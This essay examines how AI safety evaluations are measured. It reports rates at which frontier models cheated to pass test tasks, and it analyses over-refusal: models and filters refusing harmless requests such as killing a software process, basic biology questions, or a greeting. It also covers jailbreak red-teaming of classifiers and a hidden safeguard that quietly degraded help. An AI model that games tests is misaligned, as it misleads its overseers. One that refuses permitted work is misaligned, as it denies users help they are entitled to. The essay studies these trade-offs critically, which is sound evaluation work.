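Reports of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much more readers learn from the rate of cheating than from the fact that a model cheated. The headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) is accurate. But if five models each did 475 runs, with only a 1 per cent chance of cheating in each run, there would still be a 96 per cent chance that all five cheated at least once. The actual rates were much higher, ranging from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent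 for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of its 475 runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

Readers also need to know what each rate is a share of. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compares several audits of cheating on cybersecurity tasks:

| Audit | Cheating found | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.3% | All logs |
| Meerkat study | 3.4% | Successful runs |
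| Kouremetis | 37.1% | Successful runs |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because their denominators differ. In Kouremetis's baseline test, models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks and solved 26.1 per cent without cheating. Passes that involved cheating were therefore about 15 per cent of all runs, roughly 50 times NIST's figure.

Different models and test conditions may explain much of the remaining gap, and missed cases may explain some of it. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which guards against false flags. It did not have the same protection against missed cases, and it warned readers to treat its figures as what its tool had detected and not to draw firm conclusions about any model's behaviour.

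Even an accurate cheating rate measures only one kind of failure. An agent that did nothing would never cheat, and one that asked permission at every step might score nearly as well. Kouremetis's figures are more useful here because they include the share of tasks that models solved honestly. A strict warning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. If the honest solve rate also fell, the warning would have discouraged legitimate work too, and the cheating rate alone would show only the improvement.

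## Red-teaming for harmful answers and the cost of refusing harmless requests

Red-teaming is a search for harmful outputs. Testers try to get a model to help with something its developer forbids, such as making a chemical weapon, and report each success. Many look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. Some testers are people and others are AI agents, like the automated auditors described earlier.

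The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Other researchers count the serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, or the hours it takes to find one.

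A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all of these measures. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have become better at recognizing dangerous requests, but its score would also have risen if it had only become more reluctant to discuss security. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester has to measure over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests.

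### How findings turn into refusals

Developers use red-team findings to train the model to refuse, or to train a filter, usually a smaller AI model that reads the conversation and blocks harmful parts. Either way, a successful attack becomes an example of something to refuse. But harmless requests can look much like harmful ones. Programmers often need to "kill" a process (stop a running program), and a model that has learned to refuse questions about killing people may refuse to help. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found that safety examples in training can make models reject safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

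If red-teamers report only harmful answers, the next round of training contains nothing to correct refusals of harmless requests. This is the same one-way drift as in the earlier model of repeated reviews. These refusals are unusually easy to measure, because a tester can ask harmless questions and count how many are refused.

Mistakes in grading can add to the drift. Sharma, Tong and colleagues acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that their automated grader had difficulty telling harmless knowledge from usable instructions. If a grader marks answers about ordinary chemistry as harmful and the developer trains a model on those grades, the model learns to refuse ordinary chemistry questions.

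In June 2026, Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict filters on cybersecurity and biology when Amazon researchers bypassed them and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Because of this single finding, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic didn't say how much more often. It had also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the new filter may not have prevented much harm.

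### Safe prompts beside unsafe ones

XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests and how often it answers unsafe ones. It contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts that Röttger and colleagues made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, they paired a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. A model will get one of the two wrong if it refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" or if it answers everything.

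They tested three models, two of them with and without an added safety instruction:

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original instruction | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety instruction | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, without it | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

The Mistral results are good evidence that a one-sided fix causes over-refusal, because only the instruction changed. Without it, the model answered even the most unsafe prompts. Adding it reduced unsafe answers but raised the share of safe prompts that the model fully or partly refused from 2 to 19 per cent. Llama 2 even declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Meta dropped Llama 2's original instruction after criticism that included an early version of the study.

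GPT-4 did much better on both kinds of prompt. It refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and answered most of the safe ones, though it needlessly refused some questions to protect the privacy of fictional characters. A developer can therefore reduce both kinds of error by using a model that better distinguishes safe prompts from unsafe ones, whereas a safety instruction may mostly shift the threshold for refusing.

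XSTest soon became too easy for newer models such as Llama 3, which Cui and colleagues found could answer nearly all of its safe prompts. They therefore automated the search for harder ones. An AI model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each as five harmless ones that other models might still refuse. Three more models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was really harmless. This is red-teaming aimed at refusals of harmless requests instead of harmful answers. The resulting benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything.

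Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing the hard safe ones was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. The Claude models of the time refused the most prompts of both kinds, and the Mistral models accepted most prompts of either kind. Later versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer safe prompts but also fewer toxic ones. The models seem to have differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they told toxic prompts from safe ones. Still, newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors.

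Some of the "safe" prompts are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8 per cent of the 80,000 prompts that pass the vote, or about 1,440, are toxic. The share could be much higher in the hard subset, which consists of prompts that several leading models refused, because models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful. Some apparent over-refusals in that subset could therefore be correct.

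### Filters with a limit on false flags

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests when they built filters to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with written lists of what to block and what to allow. An AI model wrote example conversations from both lists, and they trained the filters on those conversations.

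Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filter and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unfiltered model would give. The filter also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was not ready to use, though the red-team result alone would have suggested that it was.

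For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of harmless topics and set a limit on false flags. They tried many thresholds and chose those that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding the limit, using OR-Bench as one of the tests. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a further improvement:

| Filter | Topics covered | Effect on ordinary traffic |
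|---|---|---|
| Early version | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% refused |
| Improved version | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.7% wrongly refused |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more refusals |
| January 2026 version | All four kinds of weapon | 0.05% flagged |

The chemical weapons filter blocked 95 per cent of jailbreaks in automated tests, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists will have had more trouble than the average user.

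The January 2026 system checks conversations in two stages. A first filter screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second filter. The first filter needs little compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already done. It can flag conversations at a low threshold without annoying many users because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a method that extracted highly detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

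Cunningham and colleagues also compared two of their earlier designs using a method other red-teamers could copy. They set both to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that neither could look safer by refusing more. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. The newer design looks about twice as robust, but the counts are small. Even if the two were equally robust, attackers would have about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer vulnerabilities in the newer one.

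### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives both error rates for sensitive topics in seven languages. These are the results without a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model:

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmlessly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% |
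| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.86% | 0.01% |

The models that handled harmful requests best also refused harmless requests most often, although all these refusal rates are tiny and some of the gaps are within the margin of error. The Claude.ai system prompt raised both the share of harmful requests that Fable 5 handled safely, to 98.51 per cent, and the share of harmless requests it refused, to 0.49 per cent.

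That is a good tradeoff if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. With 10,000 of each, the system prompt prevents 157 harmful answers and adds 48 refusals of harmless requests. If only one sensitive request in 1,000 is harmful, it adds about 300 such refusals for each harmful answer it prevents.

Users had a much worse experience than one would expect from the 0.01 per cent figure. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports complaints of refusals over a greeting, a security architect's résumé and software for managing a laboratory. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 exam questions to the model through Anthropic's coding tool. The filters blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked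 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

Both sets of figures can be right. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the system usually passes it to an Opus model, and Anthropic's test probably counted that model's reply as an answer. The anonymous tester, working in the coding tool, got an error message instead. The two tests also covered different topics. Anthropic had said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but if 3 per cent of sessions concerned biology, the filters could interrupt all of them and still stay below 5 per cent.

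Blocks also distorted tests of Fable 5's ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent. The model refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI.

Anthropic had expected much of this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, then rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85 per cent fewer biology queries to a weaker model. Health and classroom questions should now mostly get through, but queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology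 research or drug development.

After the Amazon report, Anthropic had given a figure for the attacks its new filter blocked but not for the harmless requests it flagged. In the biology announcement, it gave a figure for the harmless requests flagged but said only that the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those with both good and bad uses). Outsiders cannot tell in either case how much of one error Anthropic accepted to reduce the other.

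### Whether the trade-off has eased

The trade-off has eased a good deal since 2023. The improved filters refuse far less ordinary traffic than the early version, and some recent models do well on both measures. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI's system card for Astra plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra scores higher than the company's earlier models on both. OpenAI built its safety tests from difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users encounter either error.

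But a developer can still reduce one error at the expense of the other. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but gave somewhat more undesirable answers to harmful requests than Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its greater hacking ability. Its cybersecurity filters produce fewer false flags than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

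Much of the remaining over-refusal comes from filters around the model, and it mainly affects people in a few fields. The average false-flag rate across all users can therefore be very low while biologists find the product unusable, which is a good reason to publish the rates by subject.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

Anthropic defends its launch filters on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. If that is true, the threshold rule given earlier supports very broad filters. Suppose wrongly blocking a question costs a user $1 of inconvenience, and answering a real attacker does $1 billion of damage on average. The filter should then block any question with more than about a one in a billion chance of coming from an attacker.

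The argument is stronger when a flagged request falls back to a weaker model, because the user still gets an answer and loses less from a false flag. Broad filters can also be better than a delayed release. Anthropic says refining its filters first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the biology and security filters frustrating but accepts that Anthropic was consistent in imposing them.

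But the calculation depends just as much on the cost of a refusal. If the user is a drug researcher who loses $1,000 worth of work, the threshold rises from one in a billion to one in a million. Refusals can also lead to deaths. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make some vaccines, and a security engineer who can't get help finding a flaw may leave it for an attacker to find.

A developer also needs to know how many more harmless requests a filter refuses when it is made stricter. Suppose a filter receives a million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones. A stricter setting raises the share of dangerous requests it blocks from 99 to 99.5 per cent, and the share of harmless ones from 5 to 10 per cent. On average, the stricter setting prevents half a dangerous answer and adds 50,000 refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does more than 100,000 times as much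 harm as a refusal. Help with a biological weapon may well be that harmful, but help with picking a lock is very unlikely to be. A developer who measured only the share of dangerous requests blocked would choose the stricter setting in both cases.

Users can't help count refusals they don't notice. Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that, without telling users, made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced AI models. Willison (2026) drew attention to it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and reproduced a statement in which Anthropic explained its reasoning. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, Anthropic said, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and produce very few false flags. But users who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether they had been falsely flagged. Within days, Anthropic apologized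 and made the safeguard visible, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

Knowing more about the user can reduce both errors, because the same question about a virus is much less worrying from a verified vaccine researcher than from a stranger. Anthropic has begun giving verified life scientists access to some models with looser biology filters. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Both companies will misjudge some people. A legitimate researcher who fails verification, or whom OpenAI wrongly flags, may be refused repeatedly, so a test of these schemes would need to include such people as clean controls.
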